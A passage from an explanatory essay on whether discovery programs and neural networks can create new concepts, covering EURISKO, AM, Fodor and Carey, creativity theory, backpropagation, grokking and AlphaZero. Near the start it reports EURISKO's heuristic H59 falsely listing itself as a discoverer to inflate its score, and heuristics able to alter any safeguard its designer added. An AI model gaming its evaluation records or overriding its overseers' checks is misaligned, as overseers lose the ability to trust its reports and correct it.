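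Many of EURISKO's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Such tricks would be worthless in a real navy, but they worked in the tournament because it used the same rules as the simulator.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982, which made many of the old designs illegal or useless. EURISKO won again with fast, unarmoured ships. One of its heuristics from the previous year, that the right choice is usually nearly but not quite extreme, helped it design an important ship in the new fleet. The second win is better evidence for the value of EURISKO's heuristics than the first, because this heuristic still helped after the rules had changed.

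Lenat credited about 60% of the 1981 win to himself and 40% to EURISKO, and said neither could have won alone. The program ran for 1,300 hours, and after every 12 hours or so he reviewed the results, removed bad heuristics and rewarded the ones he liked. The percentages are his own estimate, and he reported no run without his help that would test them.

The fleet was also a case of recombination. Each ship had about 50 settings with roughly ten possible values each, which gives around 10^50 possible designs, all of them implicit in the rulebooks. Even so, the game's designers had not anticipated the lifeboat's new role, and apparently neither had Lenat.

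### The heuristic that credited itself

EURISKO gave each heuristic a worth between 0 and 1,000, based partly on the discoveries it had contributed to. One of the first heuristics the program wrote, H59, soon reached 999. Lenat could not see why it rated so highly until he watched it closely and found that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared.

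This was hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any part of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small part of the code that the rest of the system couldn't modify. He had wanted the system to be able to rewrite itself, and H59 used the same access to change the records by which he judged it. This was an early case of the score-gaming that makes such systems hard to control. Another rule, which rated all machine-made heuristics as terrible and recommended deleting them, was one of the first that EURISKO deleted as a result.

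### How much Lisp had done

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984; reprinted 1990) used Lenat's first program, AM, as an example of a wider problem in AI research. They argued that the program performed impressively but that its techniques were too obscure for other researchers to build on. The article opens with the complaint that researchers sometimes publish a theory of how a program works that does not match the program in detail. The program's success then seems to confirm the theory, and nobody examines the theory separately.

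Lenat later revised his explanation of AM's success. In 1976 he had credited its heuristics, but in the EURISKO paper he gave much of the credit to Lisp, the programming language in which he had written AM. He developed this explanation further with John Seely Brown. Their paper *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* still describes a large body of heuristics as AM's source of power, but its explanation also depends on how AM represented its concepts.

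AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The test for "set of sets" checked that a thing was a set and that each of its members was a set. Without understanding the change, AM could replace "set" with "list" throughout and get a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. John McCarthy had based Lisp on mathematical ideas about functions, so many common mathematical concepts can be written as very short Lisp programs, and a small change to one often produces another. Lenat wrote that in this light "it appears much more like a fluke that AM worked".

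The best evidence for the diagnosis comes from the heuristics, which were not as closely related to Lisp as the mathematical concepts were. Changes that had worked on the concepts nearly always ruined the heuristics, but the same kinds of change began to work once Lenat had divided the heuristics into small slots. He altered many other things during those six years, so this was not a controlled experiment. He also admitted that his argument was circular, because he had drawn his conditions for success from the same cases he used them to explain.

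Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find the causes of its successes and failures. This is a little harsh, since Lenat's thesis reports several experiments with different concepts, heuristics and scores, though none of them changed the language. A more direct test would have been to give AM the same mathematics in a less suitable language and see how much it still discovered.

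### Running out of useful concepts

AM's concepts were all definable new primitives, and they were enough to get it from sets to the factorisation of numbers. Each had a definition in Lisp, and a person could have written out "prime number" using only the concepts that Lenat supplied. The same is true of Uhr and Vossler's patches, which are statements about cells in the grid. None of these programs gained anything like the frost sensor, and they didn't need to, since the whole checkerboard or letter was already available to them.

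They did not keep it going. AM had used up the concepts close to its starting point, but not everything its language could express, since Lisp is a general-purpose language and most of mathematics was still ahead. Naming its discoveries should have helped, as D did in the search for the fan rule, because later definitions could refer to earlier concepts by name. AM did some of this when it used the existing definition of "set" to define "set of sets", but evidently not enough to keep its definitions short.

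Lenat listed four possible remedies: new ways of changing concepts, new heuristics, a new set of primitives that would make AM's definitions short again, and a human expert to work with the program. He considered the last two the most promising, although an expert was not much use in fields that had no experts yet. Today's library-learning programs also create new primitives, by turning recurring pieces of code into new instructions.

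EURISKO could add some primitives. When it designed computer chips, the slot for a device's parts grew to dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, so EURISKO split it into separate slots for gates, wires and other kinds of part. It added about one new type of slot for every seven heuristics it found. Lenat thought this was among the most important things it did, because without new slots its rules would have outgrown its vocabulary, as AM's definitions had.

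Even so, EURISKO achieved less in mathematics than with spaceships. Lenat gave it about 200 mathematical concepts and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's heuristics (243, by his later count) had done. In about 500 hours, it considered another thousand concepts and found 200 interesting ones. These included 11 valuable heuristics and 7 useful types of slot, but no powerful heuristics specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected that mathematicians had already made most of the easy discoveries, or that he had organised the mathematical knowledge too rigidly. EURISKO did better in the new field of three-dimensional chips, where about one in every 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device.

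Haase (1987) reported in *Discovery Systems* that, despite AM's apparent promise, "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". He argued that a discovery program must be able to use its new concepts as inputs to the process that produced them. AM formally met this condition, since every new concept had the same slots as the old ones, but in practice its operations could do very little with a half-page definition.

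Lenat also saw a limit that better slots would not remove. A discovery program needs a way to run experiments, and if it uses a simulator, it can only rediscover or reformulate the knowledge built into it. He wrote that a program using a simulator based on Newton's physics might come up with Newton's laws or Lagrange's version of them, "but not Einstein's".

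## Can a system outgrow the language it starts with? The argument since 1975

Lenat's remark about Newton and Einstein applied to programs that experiment in a simulator. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had already argued for a more general limit on any learner that learns by testing hypotheses. He published the argument in 1975 and made it again that October at Royaumont Abbey, near Paris, in a debate between the psychologist Jean Piaget and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Piaget thought that children pass through stages, each with more powerful concepts than the one before. Fodor accepted that this might happen but denied that learning could cause it.

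### Fodor's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. To learn a concept is to form hypotheses about what it applies to and test them against experience.
2. A learner can test only hypotheses that it can already express.
3. The correct hypothesis about a concept has to express that concept, or something equivalent to it.
4. So a learner can already express every concept it learns, and cannot learn a language more powerful than the one it has.

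Suppose the garden controller has to learn what "flurg" means from examples. If it means "dry and dark", the controller can test that hypothesis, because it has sensors for both. It learns a new word for a distinction it could already draw. If "flurg" means "frosty", the controller cannot form the right hypothesis.

A linguist's blog post, *Nativism, Rationalism and Empiricism-1* (2014), quotes Fodor's conclusion that "the very idea of concept learning is confused". In his view, theories of learning explain how experience leads people to hold one belief rather than another, and assume that people already have the concepts in those beliefs. Samuel's checkers program fits this description well, since it used experience only to choose among terms that Samuel had supplied.

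Fodor also concluded that people are born with most of their concepts. This conclusion needs an extra premise, which Carey (2014) sets out in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*: concepts such as "dog", whose names have no smaller meaningful parts, cannot be defined in terms of simpler concepts. If people can learn concepts only by building them from others, they cannot learn these, and virtually all of the more than 500,000 concepts in the *Oxford English Dictionary* must be innate. People can reject the premise about definitions and still accept the four steps above.

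The four steps allow other kinds of growth. As the blog post points out, new concepts could mature as teeth do, without any hypothesis testing. Fitting a frost sensor would also give the controller more expressive power. Fodor would not call that learning, but the label doesn't affect what the controller can do.

### Piaget's side

Papert (1980), in *Discussion*, distinguished two claims from Piaget's group in Geneva. Bärbel Inhelder, Piaget's colleague, said that some but not all features of language come from "sensorimotor construction", in which children build structures by perceiving and acting on objects. Piaget said that all of them do, so children need no innate core of language. Even Piaget's claim relies on sensorimotor intelligence to get started. Neither claim by itself answers Fodor, who could ask whether the child was building new structures or choosing among ones it could already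 represent.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician and AI researcher, gave a more computational reply in *Artificial Intelligence and General Development Mechanisms*. He argued that a stronger theory of learning would make it more plausible that children learn syntax. In one of his examples, a perceptron, a simple machine that adds up weighted features, learned a rule nobody had built into it. Fodor could reply that the rule corresponded to a setting of the weights, and that every setting was available before training began. Papert's claim was about plausibility and the best research strategy, so he did not need to refute Fodor outright.

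*Ever since language and learning*, a later reconstruction of the debate, concludes that new evidence has refuted Piaget's account of language and that this supports Fodor. The second conclusion doesn't follow from the first. Language could have its own specialised structure, as Chomsky thought, and children might still acquire more powerful concepts in a way neither Piaget nor Fodor described.

### Stars, kangaroos and counting

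The developmental psychologist Susan Carey tried to describe such a way in *Precis of the origin of concepts* (2011). She concedes to Fodor that infants start with some concepts and not just sensations, but argues that children later build new conceptual systems out of earlier, less powerful ones.

One of her examples is the indigo bunting, a bird that migrates by the stars. A nestling watches the night sky turn and stores the pattern of stars around the centre of rotation. In planetarium experiments, nestlings that saw the sky turn around a different point went on to treat that point as north. The bird does not compare rival hypotheses, so if this counts as learning, Fodor's first step is wrong.

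The bunting resembles Uhr and Vossler's program, which made features by copying pieces of letters. In both cases, an outsider could describe the possible results in advance: star patterns for the bunting and patches of a grid for the program. So the options may form a fixed set even if the learner doesn't store them.

Carey's second example is a person who sees a kangaroo for the first time and forms the concept "the same kind of animal as that one". No list of features defines this concept, because the person may later revise any belief about kangaroos, including the belief that they are a separate kind. It works like the name "Charlie" for the insect on the branch, which gets its meaning from pointing. Carey calls it a new primitive, but she grants that the mind already has a place for concepts of this sort. This built-in preference for ordinary kinds also explains why nobody forms the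 concept "kangadile", an animal that is a kangaroo until 2040 and a crocodile afterwards.

Her main example is counting, for which she thinks there is no prepared place. Infants can track up to three individual objects and compare larger quantities, but too roughly to distinguish 10 from 11. Small children also learn words such as "a" and "some". None of these abilities lets a child represent exactly seven.

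Children then go through what Carey calls *Quinean bootstrapping*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Soon after turning two, American middle-class children can recite "one, two, three, four" while pointing at things, but the words mean no more to them than "a, b, c, d". They learn what "one" means, then "two" about seven to nine months later, and then "three" and "four". At this stage, a child who counts three objects finds that the last word of the count is also the word for how many there are. The child matches the order of the words to the growing size of the sets and infers that the next word always means one more. This usually happens a year and a half to two years after the child learned to recite the list.

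Carey concedes that the whole numbers can be defined in some languages, since mathematicians can define them from "one" and "the next number". She does not know how much logic children start with. If it turned out to be enough to define the numbers, she would withdraw her claim that counting increases a child's expressive power. She also grants that a child who has mastered the first ten number words does not yet have the general idea of a whole number.

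A computer model by Steven Piantadosi and colleagues (2012), which Carey discusses, shows why the logic matters. They gave it concepts for sets of one to four things, the ordered list of number words, and a general logical language in which a rule could refer to itself. After evaluating more than 11,000 hypotheses, the model learned this rule: if the set has one member, say "one"; otherwise remove a member, apply the rule to what is left, and say the next word on the list. Before learning this rule, it went through much the same stages as children do.

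The model fits Fodor's description exactly, since everything it learned was a combination of what it had been given. So a sudden improvement in a child's counting doesn't show that the child has acquired a more powerful language. Carey replies that nobody has shown children have the logic the model started with. This is a fair objection to the model as an account of children, but it leaves open whether bootstrapping adds expressive power.

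Rey (2014), in *Innate and Learned*, grants that analogy and bootstrapping may explain how a concept becomes available for use, but argues that they presuppose the expressive power they are supposed to explain, because a child must be able to understand an analogy to use it. Carey answers that if people "possess" every concept they could come to use, the claim that they possess those concepts from birth is empty. A commenter on the blog post made a similar point about Louis XIV, who presumably lacked the concept of a smartphone but would have acquired it if he had been born recently.

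Rey is interested in what a mind could express in principle, and Carey in what it can actually think with at a given age. The difference is much like the one between the 16 rules the controller could express and the rules a search can find within its budget. Even if there is a fixed limit on what a mind could express, the range of what it can actually use can grow enormously.

### Searching for a better space

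The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made a similar distinction for creativity. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) summarises her three types. Combinational creativity joins features of existing ideas. Exploratory creativity moves through a space of ideas while keeping to its rules, as when a chess player finds a new opening. Transformational creativity changes those rules, as when someone invents a chess piece that moves in a new way, so that people can have thoughts that were previously "literally inconceivable".

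In 2006, the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins formalized Boden's account. He began with a universe of all possible concepts. One set of rules determines which concepts belong to the current space, another determines how the system moves from one concept to the next, and a third assigns a value to what it finds. The system explores when it searches with these rules, and it transforms the space when it changes the rules for membership or movement.

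But rules can also be written in a language. All the possible sets of rules therefore form a space, and a system that looks for a better set is searching that space. Wiggins concluded that transformational creativity is exploratory creativity in the space of possible rule sets.

In the garden, the universe might be the 16 rules for two sensors. Suppose the designer allows only the four rules that never water in the dark. To transform this space, the controller would replace those four with another collection of rules. There are 2^16, or 65,536, possible collections, so searching through collections is a much larger task than searching through individual rules. However, none of the collections contains a rule that responds to frost.

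Wiggins's result holds because his universe contains every concept from the start. A real system starts with particular sensors and instructions, and may be unable to represent some of the concepts in that universe. Searching among spaces also requires a way to score them, which is harder than scoring the ideas within them, because a space may be valuable for ideas nobody has found yet.

### Every program is already in the language

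An even simpler argument that nothing new can appear comes from computing. A universal programming language can express every program that any computer could run. So if a program invents a function, rewrites its own rules or designs another programming language, the result could already have been written in the original language. On this view, AM never left the fixed space of Lisp programs, and no successor could either.

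This is correct for definable primitives. It doesn't apply to the frost sensor, because a program can compute only with the inputs it gets, even in a universal language. For definable primitives, the best reply concerns the resources required.

If a language has ten symbols and a problem's shortest solution is 20 symbols long, there are 10^20 strings of that length. A computer that tests a million a second would need about 3 million years to try them all. Adding an eleventh symbol that can be defined using the original ten doesn't change which programs the language can express, but it can shorten the solution. If the solution shrinks to six symbols, there are 11^6 strings of that length, or about 1.8 million, and the computer can test them all in under two seconds.

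The new symbol slows the search for any solution that doesn't use it. If such a solution is 20 symbols long, the computer now has to search 11^20 strings, about 6.7 times as many as before, which takes about 21 million years instead of 3 million. Ten useless primitives would double the original alphabet and make the original search about a million times longer. A system that keeps every new concept it generates will therefore soon perform worse, which is one reason AM dropped its uninteresting ones.

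The comparison also leaves out the time needed to find the primitive. Suppose the primitive stands for a piece of code eight symbols long that appears twice in the solution. Each use shortens the program by seven symbols, so its length drops from 20 to 6. There are 10^8 possible pieces of that length. If the computer has no information about which one to name, it may have to try all 1.8 million short programs with each of them, which would take about five and a half years. That is still far less than 3 million years, because the search takes advantage of the repetition in the solution.

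If the solution uses the primitive only once, the piece must be 15 symbols long to give the same saving. Trying every such piece with every short program would take longer than the original search. In this case, the primitive helps only if the system has already found it on an easier problem where it was useful. Library-learning programs such as DreamCoder apply this idea by naming pieces of code from problems they have solved.

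Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, discuss an extreme version of the universal-language argument. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a very short program that runs every computable universe, a little at a time. Its output eventually includes every computable history of discovery, but it gives no quick way to recognise the one that somebody wants. Knowing that a solution is somewhere in the space is therefore almost no help in reaching it. The same problem arises with a list of all 10^20 strings of 20 digits, because specifying a string's position on the list takes about as many digits as writing out the string.

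### When an observer has to add a category

In Cariani's account, a system has gained a new primitive if an observer who can no longer predict the system has to add a category to predict it again, because the old categories are not enough. This test avoids the question of what a language contains in principle.

Suppose an observer records soil moisture, daylight and watering, but knows nothing about the inside of the controller. The controller then starts watering only in the dark. The observer's predictions fail for a while, but a new table with the same three columns corrects them. Later, an electrician installs the frost sensor. The predictions then fail on some dry nights, and no table with those columns can correct them. They work again once the observer adds a column for frost.

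The test can give a false positive when the system has a memory that the observer can't see. If a controller waters on every third dry night, the observer has to add a column for the number of dry nights since the last watering, even though the controller needs only an ordinary counter and no new contact with the world. Cariani therefore excludes hidden states when he claims that pure computation can generate new combinations but not new primitives.

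The argument depends heavily on that exclusion. An observer who can see the complete state of a deterministic program and knows its rules can always predict the next state and never needs another category, so pure computation fails the test by definition. But an observer who knew the position of every atom in Pask's dish and had unlimited computing power would not need to add "sound" as a category either. The ear counts as new because the observer has a coarser description of the dish than of the program.

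The two cases differ in practice because a computer's designers specify its complete set of states, while nobody has had such a description of a dish of iron threads. Layzell knew every switch on his board and still didn't expect his circuits to pick up radio signals. Cariani's distinction is therefore useful to an engineer, although it doesn't prove that matter can create something computation never could.

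In Cariani's view, a program can go beyond its original primitives if something connects it to the world or to people. New sensors are one way to do this. Cariani also describes prostheses, such as a Geiger counter, which turns radiation into clicks so that people can detect it without any change to their ears. A third way is active measurement, in which a system acts on something and observes the result, as a child does when poking an object to see whether it moves.

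Active measurement could even help the two-sensor controller. On a dry night, it could open the tap briefly and then check the soil sensor, which will still read "dry" if the pipe has frozen. With a little memory, the controller could therefore detect a hard frost without a frost sensor. The distinctions a system can define depend on what it can do and remember, as well as on its sensors.

### The uses of a screwdriver

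In 2021, the biologist Stuart Kauffman and the computer scientist Andrea Roli approached the problem by asking about the uses of objects. A screwdriver can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a pole, spear a fish. They argued that nobody can list all its uses in advance. The uses have no natural order that leads from one to the next, and nobody can deduce that a screwdriver can be a spear from the fact that it can be a wedge. Kauffman and Roli concluded that set theory can't describe these uses, because nobody can say exactly which ones belong to the set, and that nobody can use a theory based on sets to deduce how living things will evolve.

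In 2022, Roli, Kauffman and the biologist Johannes Jaeger applied the argument to AI. Organisms find and exploit new opportunities for action, or *affordances*, in their surroundings. The three argued that an algorithm can't do this in the same open-ended way, because it works within a space that somebody has defined beforehand. They concluded that AI research in its present algorithmic form could not achieve general intelligence, and that the same limit applies to open-ended evolution in a computer.

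The claim that no complete list of uses exists is plausible, because new uses depend on later inventions and purposes. Nobody could use a screwdriver to open a computer case before there were computers. But a system can find new uses without a complete list. EURISKO, which had no such list, found a new use for a lifeboat entirely inside a simulator with fixed rules.

The step from "nobody can list them" to "no algorithm can find them" is also weak in mathematics. Alan Turing's work implies that no program can print a list of exactly those programs that run for ever. Yet a program can print all programs in order of length, including those that run for ever, but it can't always tell which ones those are. The uses of a screwdriver may pose a similar problem. A computer could print every description of up to a thousand letters, but it would still need a way to tell which ones described good uses.

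Kauffman, Roli and Jaeger have a stronger case if their claim is about relevance. An algorithm needs some measure of whether a new use is worth having, and a designer who hasn't thought of the use may choose a score that doesn't reward it. Layzell's evolved radio is a partial counterexample even to this claim, because his score was loose enough to reward a use he hadn't imagined for the printed tracks on his board. But the board was physical, so the case fits Cariani's claim about coupling better than a general claim about what algorithms can't do.

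López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also contrast systems confined to a fixed set of rules with living systems that rebuild their own possibilities. They argue that an open-ended system reconstructs the variables, ways of measuring, means of acting and standards that define its future survival. However, they object to theories that treat agency as an unexplained property of living things. They propose a list of measurable signs, including changes in a system's affordances, so that an experiment could count against the claim that a system has this ability. The argument about screwdrivers lacks such a test, because even if a machine found a hundred unlisted uses, the argument's defenders could always say that there were more.

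### A theorem about self-extension

Hegelich and colleagues also offer what looks like a proof that a fixed system can't extend itself indefinitely. They model an intelligent system as a series of formal systems, each with a language, axioms and rules of proof. Gödel showed that any such formal system leaves some statements undecided if it is consistent, can express basic arithmetic, and has axioms that an algorithm can list. The next system in the series settles at least one of these statements and has undecided statements of its own.

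The theorem concerns the history of the series, meaning the list of all its systems so far. Its measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints something. Hegelich and colleagues assume what they call persistent algorithmic novelty: given the whole history, it always takes at least a certain number of extra bits to specify the next system. Call this minimum *c*, leaving aside a small correction that grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The proof then takes three steps:

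1. After *n* extensions, the shortest description of the history must have grown by at least *c* × *n* bits.
2. A fixed, deterministic program with a fixed starting state can reproduce its whole history from its code, its starting state and the number *n*. To write down *n* takes only about 2 log₂ *n* bits.
3. For large enough *n*, *c* × *n* exceeds the number of bits available, so no such program can produce the history.

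For example, suppose the program and its starting state take up a million bits and every extension must add one bit. The program will fail to meet this requirement after at most about 1,000,040 extensions, ignoring small constants.

The proof is correct, but the assumption contains nearly all of the conclusion. Every state of a closed deterministic program follows from the one before, so such a program never adds information in this sense, apart from the number of steps. Assuming that each extension adds information that nobody could compute from the past therefore already excludes such programs. Hegelich and colleagues say that the theorem doesn't stop a fixed program from producing endless apparent complexity.

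The assumption also excludes much that people would call new. Starting with true axioms for arithmetic, a program could add the statement that those axioms are consistent, then the statement that the enlarged set is consistent, and so on. Each new set would prove something the previous one could not. But a short program generates the entire series, so it has no persistent algorithmic novelty, while a system that recorded a coin toss at every step would almost certainly have a lot of it.

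Hegelich and colleagues list four things that could change to keep novelty going: the system's language, its rules, its description of itself, or the information it receives from outside. But if a fixed program changes its own language, rules or self-description, those changes also follow from its starting state. Only outside information avoids the theorem's limit. They accept that the same limit applies to a finite group of fixed agents, and add an external memory with no set maximum size. The group can then avoid repeating itself, but if the agents are deterministic and only they write to the memory, its contents still follow from how they started.

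This brings them close to Cariani's view that a program needs contact with the world. But Kolmogorov complexity measures how much information comes in, while Cariani was concerned with the kinds of distinction a system can make. If the two-sensor controller recorded its readings every day, its records might keep gaining new information for as long as it ran, because the weather is hard to predict. The records would still not show which dry nights had frost.

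## Neural networks that learn their own features, 1986 to 2025

Samuel's checkers program could learn how much each of its terms mattered, but it couldn't create better ones. The perceptron in Papert's example had the same limitation, because it adjusted only the weights on features that somebody had already chosen. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a way to train the features too.

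The network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained with their method, backpropagation, has "hidden" units between its inputs and outputs. A designer chooses how many hidden units there are and what they connect to, but training determines what each one responds to. Rumelhart and colleagues considered this ability to create useful new features the main difference between backpropagation and the perceptron's learning procedure.

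### A hidden unit for the fan

The garden controller's fan shows why hidden units matter. It should run when exactly one of the two sensors reads "yes". Suppose the controller counts "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, multiplies each reading by a weight, and runs the fan if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold can't be below zero, or the fan would run when both sensors read "no". Each weight must exceed the threshold by itself, so that either sensor alone can turn on the fan. But then the two weights together also exceed it, so any weights that meet these conditions also run the fan when both sensors read "yes".

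In a book chapter on the same method, *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart and colleagues solve the problem by adding one feature, a unit H that is 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. A + B − 2H is then 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 in the other cases, so a threshold of one half separates them.

A person can work out H by hand. Backpropagation gets to such features through many small corrections:

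1. The network computes its output for an example, and the training program compares it with the right answer.
2. For each hidden unit, the program calculates how a slightly stronger response would have changed the error. This depends on the error at the output and on the weight between the unit and the output.
3. The program multiplies the result by the slope of the unit's response curve and by each of the unit's inputs. This gives the effect of each incoming weight.
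4. It moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

Suppose H already has a weight of −2 to the output but responds to the sensors more or less at random. When both sensors read "yes" and the fan wrongly runs, a stronger response from H would have helped, so training strengthens its connections from both sensors. When only A reads "yes" and the fan wrongly stays off, a weaker response would have helped, so training weakens the connection from A. Over many examples, H can become a detector for "both", although nobody designed it to be one. The starting weights have to be random because two hidden units with identical weights would get identical corrections and stay identical.

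Uhr and Vossler's program also made its own features, but it copied and discarded whole patches. Backpropagation can gradually improve a feature that is only slightly useful, much as Thompson's circuits improved once he scored their average voltage.

### How much adjustable features can save

The 1986 chapter points out that a network with the right connections and enough hidden units can produce any mapping from its inputs to its outputs. In *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Barron (1993) showed how many units are enough for a large class of functions.

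Barron's network has *d* inputs and one layer of *n* hidden units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result through an S-shaped curve. The network's output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Barron considers functions that don't oscillate too much. To measure oscillation, he writes a function as a sum of waves, multiplies the strength of each wave by its frequency, and adds up the results to get a number *C*. His class contains every function whose *C* is below some limit.

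Barron proved two results about the average squared error:

- If training may adjust the units, some network with *n* units has an error of at most C²/*n*.
- If somebody picks *n* features before knowing the function, and training may adjust only their weights, then some function in the class has an error of at least a constant times *n*^(−2/*d*). This holds however cleverly they choose the features.

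The first proof treats the function as an average over a huge population of possible units. A random sample of *n* units estimates this average with a squared error that falls as 1/*n*, as in an opinion poll. The second proof uses the fact that in high dimensions there are a great many waves that are useless for approximating one another. Given 2*n* such waves, *n* fixed features can capture on average at most half of a wave's squared size, so they miss at least half for at least one wave.

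For *d* = 20 and *n* = 10,000, ignoring constants, the error is 1/10,000, or 0.0001, with adjustable units and 10,000^(−0.1), or about 0.4, with fixed features. This comparison slightly favors the network, which has 220,001 adjustable numbers, while the fixed list has only about 10,000. But even with 220,001 fixed features, the error only drops to about 0.29. At these rates, halving the error takes twice as many adjustable units but 1,024 times as many fixed features.

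However, Barron's theorem doesn't prove an advantage for a network of 10,000 units. With his constants, the lower limit on the error of 10,000 fixed features is only about 0.00000002 × C², far below the 0.0001 × C² that he guaranteed for the network. Fixed features may do much worse than this lower limit, but it doesn't exceed the network's guarantee until *n* reaches roughly 100 million. The theorem shows that adjustable units do better when *d* is at least 3 and *n* is large enough. Also, C can grow exponentially with *d*, in which case the network needs an enormous number of units too.

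The theorem also doesn't show that training will find the good units. Barron showed that a program could choose them one at a time and still achieve the 1/*n* rate, but each choice may require a difficult search. He knew of no method that provably found accurate networks in a reasonable time, and wrote that he had avoided the curse of dimensionality in accuracy "but not in terms of computational complexity". *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks* later extended the result to networks fitted to a limited number of examples, which made it more realistic but didn't solve the search problem.

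Later work compared trained features with *kernel methods*. A kernel method uses a fixed measure of similarity to compare a new input with each training example, and learns only how much weight to give each example. It therefore has one feature per example, so the second half of Barron's argument applies to it. Suppose there are 100 yes/no inputs, and the right answer is "yes" when an odd number of five particular inputs are "yes", which is a larger version of the fan rule. The five inputs can be chosen in about 75 million ways, each giving a different rule, and if all inputs are equally likely, these rules are useless for approximating one another. So with fewer than about 38 million examples, any kernel method does badly on at least one of them.

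In 2020, Amit Daniely and Eran Malach proved that gradient descent, the step-by-step correction used in backpropagation, can learn rules of this kind with a network that has one hidden layer. They also proved that no method that only weights a fixed set of features can learn these rules efficiently from the same inputs. Unlike Barron's theorem, their result covers training, but it holds only for certain distributions of inputs. Learning such rules can be very hard when the inputs are completely random.

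### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out almost completely what the hidden units compute in a small network that adds numbers modulo 113 (totals start again from 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37). Theorems about accuracy don't show what a trained network's hidden units compute.

The network was a one-layer *transformer*, a small version of the network type used in language models, with 512 hidden units in its main processing layer. It received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, for 40,000 passes through the data. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed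 improvement *grokking*.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. For a whole number *k*, it represents *a* by the sine and cosine of 2π*ka*/113, and does the same for *b*. It then combines them with the school formula

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

and the matching one for sines. This adds the angles, and going past a full turn takes care of starting again at 0. Finally, the network scores every possible answer *c* by the cosine of 2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113, which is largest when *c* is right.

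A single value of *k* would not separate the answers well. With *k* = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbour scores 0.998. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbour about −2, because the five waves all peak together only at the right answer.

Wave-like patterns could be a by-product of some other method, so Nanda and colleagues also intervened in the network. Removing the five key frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. Replacing the network's output scores with a weighted sum of five cosines reduced the error on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These results are unusually strong evidence that they had found the method the network actually uses.

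They could also follow the method as it formed. The network first memorised the training pairs, then gradually built the trigonometric method alongside the memorised answers. Accuracy did not reflect this steady progress, which lasted thousands of passes through the training data. The sudden jump in accuracy came only later, when *weight decay*, a constant pressure towards smaller weights, removed the memorised answers.

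The mathematics was centuries old, and anyone could define the sine of the angle that represents a number, but nobody had given the network sines or told it to use a circle. The task alone does not determine what a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), a follow-up study, reviews earlier work in which different training settings produced different circuits, and in which simpler networks without attention used every available frequency, not just a few.

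Researchers found multiplication harder to explain. A network trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use all frequencies at once, so its method looked much messier. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that the network turns multiplication into addition by representing numbers as powers of a single number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. When researchers describe the network using waves over these exponents, rather than over the numbers themselves, it is about as tidy as the one that adds. So a representation can look disordered only because the observer is describing it in the wrong terms.

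### Chess concepts for grandmasters

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network that were not there before training. A network like this can learn the sort of concept that Samuel had to write by hand, such as mobility.

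In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero selected in a position with worse lines from its search. Their candidate concepts were directions in the network's internal activity, each using as few units as possible, along which the selected line scored at least as high as the worse ones at every move.

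Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove most of the candidates. For the first, they took an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's example positions. They trained this "student" on some of the examples and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second removed 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them at least as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games. At these rates, about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

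Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the concepts. They worked through a first set, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
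| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to 24 of 51. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The gain is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published figure suggests.

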